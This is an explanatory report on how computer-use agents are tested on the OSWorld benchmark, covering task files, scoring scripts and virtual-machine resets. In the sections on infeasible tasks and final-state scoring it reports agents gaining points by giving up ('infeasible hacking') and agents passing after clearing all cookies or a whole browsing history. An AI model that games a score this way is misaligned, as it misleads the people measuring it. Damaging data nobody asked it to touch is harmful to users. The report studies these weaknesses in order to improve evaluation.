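# Evaluating computer-use agents on real desktop operating systems: GUI grounding, state reset and the OSWorld benchmark

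## What a computer-use agent does and how one is tested

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that operates a computer much as a person does. It reads the screen and issues mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, or short pieces of code that produce them. A user might ask one to fill in a spreadsheet, change a browser setting or save the attachments from an email. To test an agent, researchers give it a task on a computer and check what it has done.

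The leading benchmark for computer-use agents is OSWorld, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *OSWORLD* (2024). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. OSWorld runs agents on a complete desktop operating system, mostly Ubuntu, a version of Linux. According to the benchmark's website, *OSWorld*, the team released a major revision, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 and a new version, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026.

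The website divides agents into general models, which can do many things besides use a computer; specialised models, trained only for computer use; and "agentic frameworks", which commonly have one model plan and another find the place to click. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) instead distinguishes agents that look at screenshots and click from agents that type commands and read text back. A typed command returns an exit code that signals success or failure, while an agent working from screenshots has to judge from a picture whether its click did anything. The distinction is less clear on a full desktop, where an agent that can click can also open a terminal and type commands into it.

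### The loop

In every run, the agent receives an instruction, such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please", and a screenshot of the whole screen. It chooses an action, the machine carries it out, and the agent receives a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares that it has finished or given up, or until it has used its step budget, the maximum number of turns the testers allow. Xie and colleagues set the budget at 15. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang describe one later agent with up to 50 steps and another with up to 100.

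The harness is the software that runs this loop. It passes screenshots to the model, carries out the model's actions, and decides how much of the history the model gets to see. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, writes the agent's side of the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

where $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ the current view of the screen, $m_t$ whatever the agent retains from earlier turns, and $a_t$ the next action. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and the tilde means that the choice may involve chance. In the original OSWorld experiments $m_t$ was short: the harness supplied the three most recent observations and actions.

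Harnesses also translate an agent's output into desktop actions, and small differences in how they do this matter when comparing results. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) gives positions on a 1000 × 1000 grid, which the harness rescales to a screen of 1280 × 800 pixels. *cua-speedrun* (2026) supplies screenshots of 1920 × 1080 pixels, converts each model's coordinates to desktop pixels, and accepts several actions in one batch. OSWorld's agents write Python code using pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard, and they can put actions inside a loop. A budget of 15 steps therefore limits how many times the agent can look at the screen and decide what to do, but the agent can click many more times than that.

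A screenshot is the observation closest to what a person sees. OSWorld can also supply an accessibility tree, a structured text list of interface elements, with their names and positions, that the operating system provides for screen readers and other assistive software. The raw tree can run to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Xie and colleagues filtered it to each element's type, name, text, position and size, after which roughly 90% of single observations fit within about 6,000 tokens. The tree's quality depends on the labels that application developers supply, which are poor in some applications.

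### The formal definition

Xie and colleagues define a task as a partially observable Markov decision process $(S, O, A, T, R)$, a standard model of sequential decisions made with incomplete information.

| Symbol | In plain words | In the slide task |
|---|---|---|
| $S$, states | Everything true of the machine at one moment | The presentation in memory and on disk, the clipboard, all open windows |
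| $O$, observations | What the agent receives | The instruction, plus a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both |
| $A$, actions | What the agent may do | `click(x, y)`, `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')`, typing, scrolling, dragging |
| $T: S \times A \to S$, transition | How the machine changes after an action | The copied slides appear after a paste |
| $R: S \times A \to [0,1]$, reward | The score, from 0 to 1 | 1 if the final presentation is right |

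"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state itself. A screenshot does not show what is on the clipboard or whether a file in another folder has changed, so an agent that forgets what it copied cannot find out by looking at the screen. The notation makes the machine look more predictable than it is. A click on a half-loaded web page can have a different effect from the same click a second later, so $S$ has to include the loading page and, in principle, the remote server that sends it.

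The agent can also use three special actions, WAIT to let time pass, DONE to declare the task finished, and FAIL to declare it impossible. FAIL is sometimes correct because OSWorld includes a few impossible tasks, such as requests for a feature the program lacks. The agent receives a reward only at the end of the task. The reward is 1 for full success or a correct FAIL, a value between 0 and 1 for partial success, and 0 otherwise.

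The success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes. In OSWorld's original results, it is better understood as an average reward, because agents can earn partial credit on a task. Mixtral, an early model, scored 0.09% on the 101 tasks that involve several applications. Completing one of them would have given it 0.99%, so its score must have come from partial credit.

OSWorld's code handles the whole process with two calls, `reset` and `step`. The *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation* describes `reset` as taking a task's instruction, setup commands, success conditions and, optionally, a saved machine state to restore, and returning the first observation. In the *Quick Start* example, each later call to `step` takes one action and returns a new observation, a reward and a flag that marks the end of the run.

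### One task from start to finish

The slide task comes from a review of OSWorld by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It begins with a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint. The program runs inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system, memory and disk. Before the run, the harness restores the machine from a snapshot, a saved state of its disk and, in some systems, its memory. It then loads the task's files.

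A successful run might go as follows, with illustrative coordinates. The first screenshot shows one large slide and, on the left, a strip of thumbnails whose end is out of view. The agent issues `click(120, 300)` to select a thumbnail and `press('end')` to jump to the bottom. The next screenshot shows the last two slides, A and B. The agent clicks A, holds down Shift, clicks B, and presses `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` to copy both. It clicks B again so that the copies will land after it, and presses `hotkey('ctrl', 'v')`. Two more thumbnails appear. The agent saves with `hotkey('ctrl', 's')`, deals with any dialog box about file formats, and issues DONE.

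If the second click had missed B, the next screenshot would have shown the wrong selection and the agent could have clicked again, though each correction may use up a step.

The check starts once the agent stops. OSWorld's software can first prepare the final state, for example by bringing a window to the front and saving the file. It then fetches the relevant data from the virtual machine and runs an evaluation script. For slide-editing tasks, the script usually compares the saved presentation with a reference copy. Epoch AI stresses that only this final state counts, so an agent isn't penalized for taking an unexpected route.

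The result still has to be the expected one, but this task's instruction, "make a duplicate of the last two slides", can fairly be read in two ways. LibreOffice's *Duplicate Slide* help page states that the command puts the copy directly after the current slide, so an agent that applies it to slide A and then to slide B ends up with A, A, B, B. Copying and pasting the pair gives A, B, A, B. A check against a reference file with only one of these orders would fail the other.

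*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses what appears to be the same task, with a longer instruction that explicitly asks for A, B, A, B. The agent could use ready-made software functions as well as the mouse. It took eight actions, including two attempts at duplication that failed because it gave a wrong target position. It finished without clicking, so a test that compared clicks would have had none to compare.

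### Recorded demonstrations and live machines

Before OSWorld, many tests compared a model's clicks with a person's. Researchers recorded a person doing a task and saved the screenshot and action at each step. They then showed the model one screenshot at a time and asked for the next action. Mind2Web, Android in the Wild and OmniAct are well-known datasets of such recordings. *UI-TARS* (2025) calls this kind of testing offline evaluation and contrasts it with online evaluation, in which the agent's actions change a running system and the score depends on whether it completes the task.

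Xie and colleagues object that such a test assumes each task has only one solution. If the person in the recording duplicated the slides through the menu and the agent pressed Ctrl+C, the agent's action counts as an error even though it was valid.

The error can lower agents' scores by different amounts and so reverse their ranking. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a small example. Suppose a screen allows three actions: the recorded one, a different one that works equally well, and a bad one. One agent chooses the recorded action half the time and the equally good alternative the other half. A second agent chooses the recorded action 70% of the time and the bad one 30%. (These percentages are invented for illustration.) Matching against the recording gives the first agent 50% and the second 70%, so the second ranks higher even though it errs 30% of the time and the first never errs.

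Recorded tests also don't show how an agent handles its own mistakes. The next screenshot always comes from the person's run, so the agent never has to deal with a menu it opened by accident. Scores can therefore be too high for an agent that can't recover from errors, or too low for one that can, if the test fails a whole task after one mismatched step. *UItron* (2025) reports that on Chinese mobile apps the same models consistently scored higher live than on recordings, and attributes this to the freedom to explore and correct errors. That explanation very likely applies to desktops too, but the size of the gap may not, because the live set had only 86 tasks, chosen to avoid login problems.

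Researchers still use recordings where live testing is impractical. *PersonalAlign* (2026) uses them for Android apps because many everyday apps won't run on simulated phones, and because a person would have to review every live run. *ElderBench* (2026) reduces the single-route problem by merging several valid demonstrations of each task into a graph in which any recorded path to the end counts, though a correct route that no annotator took still fails. It also accepts clicks within 50 pixels of the recorded point.

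### Why a whole operating system is harder

Live tests existed before 2024, but most ran inside a web browser or a coding environment. MiniWoB++ and WebArena let agents act on working web pages, but Xie and colleagues point out that the two benchmarks' action sets left out ordinary actions such as right-clicking or holding Ctrl while selecting several items.

A desktop runs many programs, each with its own menus and conventions. *Surfer 2* (2025) lists three difficulties particular to desktops: varied interfaces, work that spans several applications, and the need to control the system itself. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) adds longer plans and the difficulty of finding the right element on a crowded screen. At OSWorld's default resolution of 1920 × 1080, the screen has about two million pixels, and an icon 24 pixels square covers less than 0.03% of them.

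People find desktop tasks harder as well. Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt OSWorld's tasks and a sample of 100 from WebArena. The students took a median of 112 seconds per task on OSWorld and 35 on WebArena, and got about 72% of the OSWorld tasks right, compared with 88% on WebArena. They had not used the software before, which probably explains some of the gap.

A desktop keeps an agent's changes to files, settings and open windows from one task to the next. If one run changes the default video player, the next run starts with a slightly different setup, so the two runs' scores are not quite comparable. OSWorld deliberately starts many tasks partway through someone's work, with documents already open, so it is even more important that every agent starts from the same state.

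Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone from inside the machine, such as permanently deleting a file or overwriting the only copy of a document. The virtual machine protects the computer that hosts it, and a snapshot restores the test machine. But OSWorld's machines are connected to the internet, and neither safeguard can recall an email the agent has sent. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring scripts mainly check for the requested result and do little to detect needless damage along the way. An agent that duplicated the slides as requested but also deleted an unrelated folder could still receive full marks.

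Researchers therefore draw on several kinds of evidence. Tests on still screenshots show whether a model can find the right point to click when nothing else can go wrong. Experiments on a running desktop change one thing, such as the size of a window, and measure how much that change affects the agent's performance. Whole-task scores give the share of tasks that an agent finishes, but little indication of why it fails the rest. People have to review tasks and runs by hand to find out why agents fail and whether the automatic verdicts are right. Long workflows test whether an agent that can complete a two-minute task can also complete one that takes hours.

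## How OSWorld sets and scores its tasks

The first version of OSWorld appeared in April 2024 with 369 tasks on Ubuntu. Of these, 268 involve a single application, and the other 101, which Xie and colleagues call workflows, involve several. Thirty of the 369 tasks are deliberately impossible. The team also adapted 43 tasks to Windows to compare results on the two systems. These don't count towards the main score, and users have to activate the Microsoft software before running them.

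Linux is an odd choice if the aim is to test what most people do at work. Xie and colleagues themselves put its share of desktop computers at 3.1% in 2023, against 69.5% for Windows. They chose Ubuntu mainly because it and most of its applications are open source. This avoids copyright trouble when other researchers copy the test machine, and it makes the applications easier for scoring scripts to inspect. The scripts look in different places depending on the application:

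| Application | Tasks | Infeasible | What the scoring scripts mostly inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 | The saved file |
| LibreOffice Impress (presentations) | 47 | 0 | The saved file |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 | The saved file |
| Chrome | 46 | 3 | Tabs, cookies, settings and page source |
| GIMP (image editing) | 26 | 10 | The finished image, or GIMP's settings files |
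| Ubuntu itself | 24 | 5 | Files and system settings |
| VS Code (programming) | 23 | 5 | Files, settings, and data from an add-on that the team wrote |
| VLC (video and audio) | 17 | 3 | Settings, output files and the player's web interface |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 | The user's profile folder, or the window with an unsent message |
| Several applications | 101 | 1 | A mixture of these |

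The 369 tasks start from 302 distinct states, and 134 evaluation functions score them. There are fewer functions than tasks because one function can score many tasks with different settings. For example, a function that compares spreadsheets can check many different spreadsheets.

Many published scores cover only 361 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. The other eight involve Google Drive, so the harness has to log in to a real Google account before the agent can start. Xie and colleagues warn that this can fail when the machine's internet address changes, when a firewall blocks the connection or when Google limits access. They allow testers to leave out the eight tasks, but ask them to state which set they used. An agent that completes 220 tasks, none of them among the eight, scores 59.6% on the full set and 60.9% on the shorter one. This difference is small, but it can reverse the order of two closely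 matched agents on a leaderboard.

### Where the tasks came from

The team looked for tasks that people had asked about or taught in software manuals, how-to sites, forums such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, video tutorials and online courses. They picked examples partly by views and votes. This worked well for single applications, but people rarely post questions about tasks that involve several programs, so the team wrote many of those themselves, drawing on existing examples and everyday situations. They took another 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. These are unevenly spread across applications and include 30 of the 47 presentation tasks and 26 of the 46 Chrome tasks.

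Nine computer science students, who also co-wrote the paper, spent more than three months and about 1,800 hours building and checking the tasks. Single-application tasks took 650 hours, workflows 750 and double-checking 400. Excluding double-checking, each single-application task took about two and a half hours on average, and each workflow nearly seven and a half. Preparing the starting state took roughly an hour per task, and writing and testing the scoring took about two. With double-checking included, the students spent an average of almost five hours on each task, though a typical one takes a person about two minutes to do.

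Much of this effort went into finding mistakes. Two other authors reviewed each proposed task for feasibility and ambiguity. Once a task was ready, two people who had not written it tried to complete it. The team then ran four more rounds of checks. Users still reported about 300 problems over the following 15 months.

### One configuration file, field by field

Each task is a text file in JSON, a common format for structured data. The example that Xie and colleagues print in their paper asks the agent to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of recent receipts. Its main fields are these:

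| Field | Content in the bookkeeping task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `snapshot` | The name of a saved machine state | Selects the state to restore |
| `instruction` | A request to update the spreadsheet | The text that the agent receives |
| `config` | Download the spreadsheet and receipts, then open the spreadsheet | Sets up the task |
| `postconfig` | Bring the spreadsheet's window to the front, among other steps | Prepares the machine for scoring |
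| `result` | Fetch `my_bookkeeping.xlsx` from the virtual machine | Collects the agent's work |
| `expected` | Fetch `my_bookkeeping_gold.xlsx` from online storage | Collects the reference answer |
| `func` | `compare_table` | Names the evaluation function |
| `options` | Compare listed ranges of cells, such as A1 to A8, with some tolerance | Sets the rules of the comparison |

The printed extract omits the snapshot's name, a field that OSWorld's current documentation marks as deprecated in favour of the commands under `config`. Those commands create most of the differences between tasks' starting points. They can launch a program, open web pages, run a script or wait a few seconds for a window to load.

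The steps under `postconfig` run after the agent has stopped. They may include saving the document, so an agent can pass without having saved it.

The `result` and `expected` fields each call a getter, a function that retrieves one piece of information. A getter may fetch a file, a list of cookies, the accessibility tree or the address of the current web page. The evaluator named under `func` then compares what the getters return. Because retrieval and comparison are separate, the team can reuse a getter for Chrome's cookies or a routine for comparing tables in other tasks.

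Some getters work out the right answer only when scoring begins. If a task asks how many citations a paper has, a number stored in 2024 would soon be wrong, so the getter looks up the current figure. One task in the documentation asks the agent to save a blog post as a PDF with no margins, and its `expected` getter makes a fresh PDF from the same address. But the `result` getter looks on the desktop for one exact filename, the default that Chrome takes from the page's title. If the blogger changed the title, an agent that did the task correctly would save the file under a different name and fail. The task is rated "medium" for the chance of such outside changes.

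A task can also have several acceptable outcomes. The configuration file can list more than one evaluation and join them with "or", so that the agent passes if any succeeds, or with "and", so that all must succeed. In the slide task described earlier, an "or" with two reference files would accept the copies in either order. However, the check covers only the outcomes that its writer anticipated.

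### Two scripts at work

One task asks the agent to delete any cookies that Amazon may have saved. Cookies are small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. In Xie and colleagues' simplified script, a getter reads the browser's cookie data, a rule specifies the domain `.amazon.com`, and a function called `is_cookie_deleted` checks whether any cookies from that domain remain. The agent scores 1 if none remain and 0 otherwise.

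Suppose the browser starts with cookies from Amazon, a bank and a newspaper. An agent that deletes Amazon's cookies rightly passes, whether it uses Chrome's settings or a short program. But an agent that clears every cookie also passes, because the rule checks only Amazon's cookies. The user would then be logged out of the bank and the newspaper too.

The second example is a spreadsheet task. Among other things, the agent has to rename "Sheet 1" to "LARS Resources", copy it, put the copy before "Sheet 2" and add "(Backup)" to the copy's name. The script fetches the agent's file and a reference file and passes both to `compare_table` with a list of rules. One rule checks the sheet names, and another compares the data in sheets 0 and 1, the positions (counting from zero) where the renamed sheet and its backup belong.

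The rule on names catches an agent that copies the data but forgets the suffix, and the rule on data catches one that adds an empty sheet with the right name. Neither rule checks column widths or colours, so losing them in the backup affects the score only if the task's author added a rule for them.

Both scripts read data that the application has stored, which isn't always possible. In a third example, the agent has to add the addresses of people who haven't paid their tuition to a draft email. The message is still unsent, so the script reads the accessibility tree and looks for the addresses in the "To" field of the open window. If an agent filled in the field, saved the draft and closed the window, the script couldn't find the addresses.

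### Tasks with no solution

Infeasible tasks are worth including in OSWorld, but the way it scores them is a problem. Many people ask for features that their software has dropped or never had, and an agent that recognises this is more useful than one that clicks through menus until it runs out of steps.

An infeasible task leaves no finished file to inspect, and the `infeasible` function in OSWorld's library is empty. An agent that answers FAIL gets full marks even if it hasn't looked for the missing feature or explained why the request is impossible. An agent that immediately answered FAIL to every task would score 8.1% overall (30 out of 369) and 38% on the GIMP tasks. Its overall score would have beaten 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input in the original results.

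Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents, including Gemini-Pro when it worked from screenshots alone, gained undeserved points by giving up easily. He, Jin and Liu (2025) call this "infeasible hacking" in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*. They measured it by running OSWorld with an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and with PC Agent-E, a version they had trained further on computer tasks. The original model completed 4.4% of the feasible tasks and the trained one 10.9%. On the infeasible tasks, the original scored 86.7% and the trained one 63.3%. Their overall scores were 11.1% and 14.9%, respectively.

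Training made the model about two and a half times as successful at feasible tasks, but its total score rose by only a third. The original model's 86.7% on infeasible tasks is 26 out of 30, so over 60% of its successes came from declining tasks. A weak agent gets stuck more often, and one that quits whenever it gets stuck will be right about most infeasible tasks, so the original model probably wasn't better at recognizing them.

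The distortion matters less for stronger agents, since no agent can get more than about eight points from these tasks. It can also lower a capable agent's score. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the maintainers' account of their later repairs, mentions a request to customise the background in VS Code. OSWorld had listed the task as infeasible, but models found that an extension could do it. The original scoring would have given full marks to a model that gave up and none to one that completed the task.

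He et al. suggest that future benchmarks check an agent's reasons for declaring a task impossible. It would be simpler to report scores on feasible and infeasible tasks separately, as they do in their table. This would show whether a high total comes from completing tasks or from declaring them impossible.

### What the final state shows and leaves out

OSWorld scores only the final state, so the agent can choose how to complete a task. In one run that Xie and colleagues describe, the agent had to remove the subtitles from a video and save them as a separate file. It opened a terminal next to the video player and did this with two commands.

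This freedom makes it harder to know which skill a score measures. Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and estimated that an agent can complete about 15% with only a terminal, and can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts in another 30%. That's fine for someone who only wants a spreadsheet filled in, but it makes the total score a poor guide to whether a model can operate software that can't be controlled through commands or scripts.

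Some tasks specify how the agent should do the work. One agent was asked to use GIMP to cut a two-second clip out of a video, but it used a command-line tool instead. A script that checks only the clip can't detect this, or whether an agent has downloaded the public reference file and put it in the clip's place, though Epoch AI knew of no agent that had done the latter.

Failing to check for damage is the more serious omission. The cookie example shows how an agent can do damage even in the application that the script inspects. In Windows Agent Arena, a related benchmark, He and colleagues found a real case. A user wanted to clear their YouTube history so that other entries would be easier to find. Agents that deleted the entire browsing history got full marks, even though they had also deleted the entries the user wanted to find.

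Some scripts guard against this. One of OSWorld's functions for GIMP checks both that an image has become darker and that its structure is still similar, so an agent can't pass by painting the picture black. Comparing a document with a reference file also protects it, but only against changes the comparison rules cover. There is usually no such check outside the document. Xie and colleagues say they found no efficient way to detect side effects across a whole computer. Comparing the entire disk before and after wouldn't be enough by itself, because a running system constantly changes logs, caches and temporary files, and someone would still have to decide which changes were harmful.

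The score also depends on when the check is run. He et al. gave PC Agent-E different step budgets on their revised version of Windows Agent Arena. Its score rose from 26.9% with 15 steps to 36.0% with 30, then fell to 31.4% with 50. They attribute the drop mainly to the agent failing to notice that it had finished, then carrying on and undoing its own work. Final-state scoring fairly counts such a run as a failure, since the user is left without the result, but it doesn't distinguish it from a run in which the agent made no progress.

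Scripts can also be too strict about details. *OS-Helix* (2026), which describes a more recent agent that combines clicking with code, notes that a nearly correct result can score zero because of a file attribute, and that many checks depend on a particular version of an application. A model that looks at screenshots could judge a wider range of outcomes, but it may miss small differences, and *OS-Helix* reports that developers usually keep such judgements out of the reward signal when they train agents. A script is better for catching one wrong digit in a spreadsheet, but it may not be better for checking a slide that only has to look right.

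### The same method on Windows

*Windows AgentArena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses OSWorld's framework for 154 tasks on Windows 11. It adapts about two thirds of them from OSWorld and adds new ones for programs such as File Explorer, Notepad and Paint. Its configuration files have the same structure as OSWorld's, and its scripts also inspect only the final state. The rewards follow OSWorld's scheme, including the point for declaring an infeasible task impossible. An agent can earn a fraction of a point where the script measures how closely its result resembles the target.

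Windows Agent Arena therefore inherited most of OSWorld's strengths and weaknesses, so agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests. When He and colleagues revised Windows Agent Arena, they removed the infeasible tasks, leaving 141, corrected several scripts and asked people to judge a few complex tasks. They also restored the machine before every task, which the original had not done. PC Agent-E scored 27.9% on the original benchmark and 36.0% on the revision. All these changes were made together, so the eight-point difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

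## How the test machine is reset between tasks

OSWorld's script for the Amazon cookie task passes an agent if no Amazon cookies remain in the browser. If one agent deletes them and a second agent then gets the same task on the same machine, the second can pass by answering DONE straight away.

A leftover change can also make a good agent fail. Suppose one task asks the agent to switch LibreOffice to German number formats, which use a decimal comma. In the next task, an agent types 3.5 into a spreadsheet. LibreOffice doesn't recognise this as a number and stores it as text, so the comparison with the reference file fails.

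When a benchmark reuses a machine without resetting it, changes left by one task can affect the next. An agent's score then depends partly on the order of the tasks and on how the testers divide them among machines. A state reset prevents this by returning the machine to a known starting state before each task.

Replacing the whole machine with a saved copy is easier than undoing an agent's changes one by one. Undoing them is impractical because an agent with a mouse, a keyboard and a terminal can change almost anything, and the harness has no complete list of what it changed. Replacing a virtual machine takes little more than swapping files, because its disk is a file on the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine.

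### What a snapshot contains

The simplest snapshot saves only the disk. It keeps every file, installed program and stored setting, but not open windows or unsaved work, which exist only in memory. A fuller snapshot also saves memory, the values the processor is working on, and the state of simulated devices such as the network card.

*Gym-Anything* (2026) turns ordinary software into test environments for agents. It runs its virtual machines with QEMU, an open-source program, and can save either the disk alone or the complete running machine.

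*OS-Wizard* (2026), which deals with agents for specialised software, stores the disk in one set of files and the memory in a separate file. Each saved state is a matched pair of the two. They must match because an operating system keeps part of its record of the disk in memory. If a harness combined the memory from one moment with the disk from another, the system could treat occupied space as free and overwrite a file.

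### Copy-on-write

A full disk image takes up tens of gigabytes, so copying it before every task would be slow and would quickly fill the host's disk. Most systems avoid this with copy-on-write. They keep one read-only base image and give each run an overlay, a file that starts almost empty and stores only the changes. With QEMU, the process works like this:

1. The harness creates an overlay linked to the base image and starts the virtual machine from it.
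2. When the machine reads a block (a small piece of the disk) that nothing has changed, QEMU fetches it from the base image.
3. When the machine writes to a block, QEMU puts the new version in the overlay. Later reads of that block come from the overlay, and the base image stays as it was.
4. After the agent has stopped and the scoring script has collected its data, the harness shuts down the machine and deletes the overlay.
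5. The next task starts with a new overlay on the same base image.

An agent that permanently deletes a document therefore changes only the overlay. The document is still in the base image and reappears in the next run. Many machines can also share a base image at the same time, since none of them writes to it.

Overlays can be stacked. When *OS-Wizard* saves a state partway through a run, it leaves the current overlay unchanged and writes later changes to a new one on top. To return to that state, it stops the machine, discards the working overlay and loads the saved disk and memory together.

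*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) uses stacked overlays to divide a job among several agents, so that one can start from the state another has left. Each overlay depends on those beneath it, so the system deletes the stack from the top down when the run ends. *TClone* (2026) applies copy-on-write to memory as well as files. This makes it practical to branch a live desktop, let an agent try something on one branch, and go back if it doesn't work.

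*OSGym* (2025) gets the same effect without a QEMU overlay. Each virtual machine appears to have its own complete disk image of about 24 GB, but the host's file system stores shared blocks only once and allocates new space when a machine writes to a shared block. This reduced disk use by around 88%.

### Restoring a running machine or booting a fresh one

If the snapshot contains only the disk, the machine has to boot. The operating system starts, logs in and launches its background services, and the harness then opens whatever the task needs. If the snapshot also contains memory, the machine resumes from the moment it was saved, with the same windows open. *Gym-Anything* reports that restoring both disk and memory takes about three seconds, while a reboot takes two to five minutes.

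The choice also affects how testers prepare the machine. OSWorld needs a small server inside the virtual machine to receive commands from the harness. According to OSWorld's setup tutorial for VMware, a commercial virtual machine program, testers should start this server before saving the snapshot. If they forget, the server won't be running when they restore the machine, and the harness won't be able to control it. In a later OSWorld guide to building machine images, the server starts automatically at boot, which works whether or not the saved state includes memory.

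A full snapshot also preserves nuisances, such as an open dialog box that every agent will then have to deal with. After a fresh boot, an update reminder might appear in some runs and not in others, which is arguably worse for comparing scores. Testers following the VMware tutorial turn off update reminders, the screen lock, the browser's login and translation prompts, and a request for the password to the system's store of saved logins.

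Both methods give every agent the same starting point, but the machine can still behave slightly differently from run to run. An operating system runs many processes at once, and small differences in timing can change which window opens first or whether a page has finished loading.

### OSWorld's shared snapshot and replayed setup

Xie and colleagues decided against arranging the desktop by hand and saving a full snapshot for each task that starts partway through someone's work, because each snapshot would take up gigabytes, much of it hardware state unrelated to the task.

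OSWorld uses what Xie and colleagues call a hybrid approach, with three stages. The harness first starts the virtual machine and returns it to a shared snapshot. It then downloads any files needed for the task to the host and sends them to the virtual machine over a local network. Finally, it runs commands that open the files, load web pages or change the size of a window. For one presentation task, for example, the harness goes to the fifth page of an open file and clicks in the middle of the screen. The second and third stages are optional, since some tasks need only a clean desktop.

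In an example from the VMware tutorial, the user asks the agent to remove all highlighted words from a document. The configuration file specifies the `libreoffice_writer` snapshot and one document for the harness to download to the desktop. Any number of Writer tasks could use the same snapshot, each with its own document.

If each of OSWorld's 302 starting states needed a 5 GB snapshot, the total would be 302 × 5 = 1,510 GB, or about 1.5 TB. The 5 GB figure is illustrative, but reasonable for a snapshot that includes several gigabytes of memory. The hybrid needs only one image, which XLANG Lab had reduced to 25 GB by 2025, plus the task files, which are mostly ordinary documents and pictures. Copy-on-write would shrink the disk part of each snapshot, but each ordinary full snapshot would still need its own copy of the memory.

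Scripts are also easier to maintain than full snapshots. During the 2025 repairs, XLANG Lab installed fonts whose absence had caused formatting problems in documents and presentations. With the hybrid, the team could make that change in the shared image instead of restoring, changing and saving 302 full snapshots. A snapshot of a running VMware machine also generally can't be loaded into QEMU, so a benchmark built from such snapshots would have been hard to move to other virtualization software.

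*Gym-Anything* offers a compromise that saves one checkpoint of the machine after installing the software, another after configuring it, and a third after preparing a particular task. Many tasks can share the first two checkpoints. The third takes extra space for each task but lets the task start immediately. This is worthwhile when training an agent means running the same task hundreds of times, but less useful for a benchmark that runs each task once or twice.

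The hybrid's drawback is that every part of the setup has to work every time. OSWorld originally kept its task files on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people fetched the files. The blocks disrupted evaluations until XLANG Lab moved the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

The harness keeps copies of downloaded files in a cache on the host, which can also cause trouble. The *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation* warns that if someone corrects a task file without renaming it, the harness may go on using the old copy. Resetting the virtual machine doesn't remove that copy because the cache is on the host, so the tester has to delete it by hand.

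### Reset on VMware, Docker and AWS

OSWorld first ran its virtual machines in VMware on researchers' own computers. In mid-2024 the team added support for Docker, which runs software in isolated packages called containers. A container normally shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so an ordinary Linux container can't run Windows. OSWorld therefore uses QEMU to run a complete virtual machine inside the container. For OSWorld-Verified, the team moved its own evaluations to virtual machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), mainly to run more evaluations at once.

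The reset works differently on each:

| | Saved starting state | How the machine gets back to it | What the harness finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | A snapshot, named `init_state` by default | VMware reverts the existing machine | A running desktop, with the control server already started |
| QEMU inside Docker | A disk image | The harness starts a new container with a fresh overlay | A newly booted desktop |
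| AWS | A machine image stored in the chosen region | AWS creates a new virtual machine from the image | A newly booted desktop |

The harness hides most of these differences. A single setting holds the snapshot's name on VMware and the machine image's identifier on AWS. OSWorld's *AWS* page lists a ready-made image for each supported region, so testers don't have to build their own.

OSWorld's *Docker* page gives a special command for customising the machine. It attaches the disk image directly as the boot disk, so anything the tester installs becomes permanent once the machine shuts down properly. The need for a special command suggests that ordinary runs leave the image unchanged. Using this command to run a benchmark would save each agent's changes into the next agent's starting state.

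The newest version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, still uses Docker. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it on what they describe as its standard Docker-based virtual machines.

*Multi-Agent Computer Use*, which builds on OSWorld's environment, shows that the choice of virtualization software also affects how easily a run can branch. Its VMware setup takes a snapshot before each subtask and makes a full copy of the machine when several attempts have to start from the same point, while its QEMU setup only needs to create another overlay.

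### Resets on Windows and macOS

Windows Agent Arena also runs a virtual machine with QEMU inside a Docker container and uses a script to set up each task. Bonatti and colleagues couldn't distribute a ready-made Windows image for licensing reasons, so they provide scripts that prepare a trial copy of Windows 11, which each tester downloads from Microsoft. Testers who download the trial months apart may therefore start with different versions of Windows.

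The cloud version divides the tasks evenly among several virtual machines. It creates them when a tester submits an experiment and shuts them down afterwards. He and colleagues found that the original benchmark didn't restore the machine before every task. With 11 machines, each would run 14 of the 154 tasks, and the last task on each could be affected by changes from the previous 13. Every task would start on a clean machine only if the tester used 154 of them. An agent's score could therefore depend on how many machines the tester rented.

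Xie and colleagues left macOS out of OSWorld because Apple's licence doesn't allow people to install it on other companies' computers. *Base Images*, a page from Cua, which sells tools for testing agents, lists macOS alongside Linux, Windows and Android, but the macOS version runs only on computers with Apple chips. During a benchmark run, overlays protect the base images so that each task starts clean. Resetting macOS is therefore much the same as resetting Linux, but testers can't simply run macOS on the cheapest server.

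### What a snapshot cannot restore

A snapshot covers only the virtual machine, but many of OSWorld's tasks depend on things outside it, most obviously live websites. If a shop redesigns its pages between two runs, resetting the virtual machine won't bring the old pages back.

Online accounts are harder still, because the agent can change them. For the eight Google Drive tasks, each tester has to register a private, blank account because OSWorld's maintainers don't provide a shared one. According to their instructions, people using the same account at the same time would interfere with each other's resets and scoring. For example, one tester's harness might clear the account's files for a new task while another tester's agent was still editing them.

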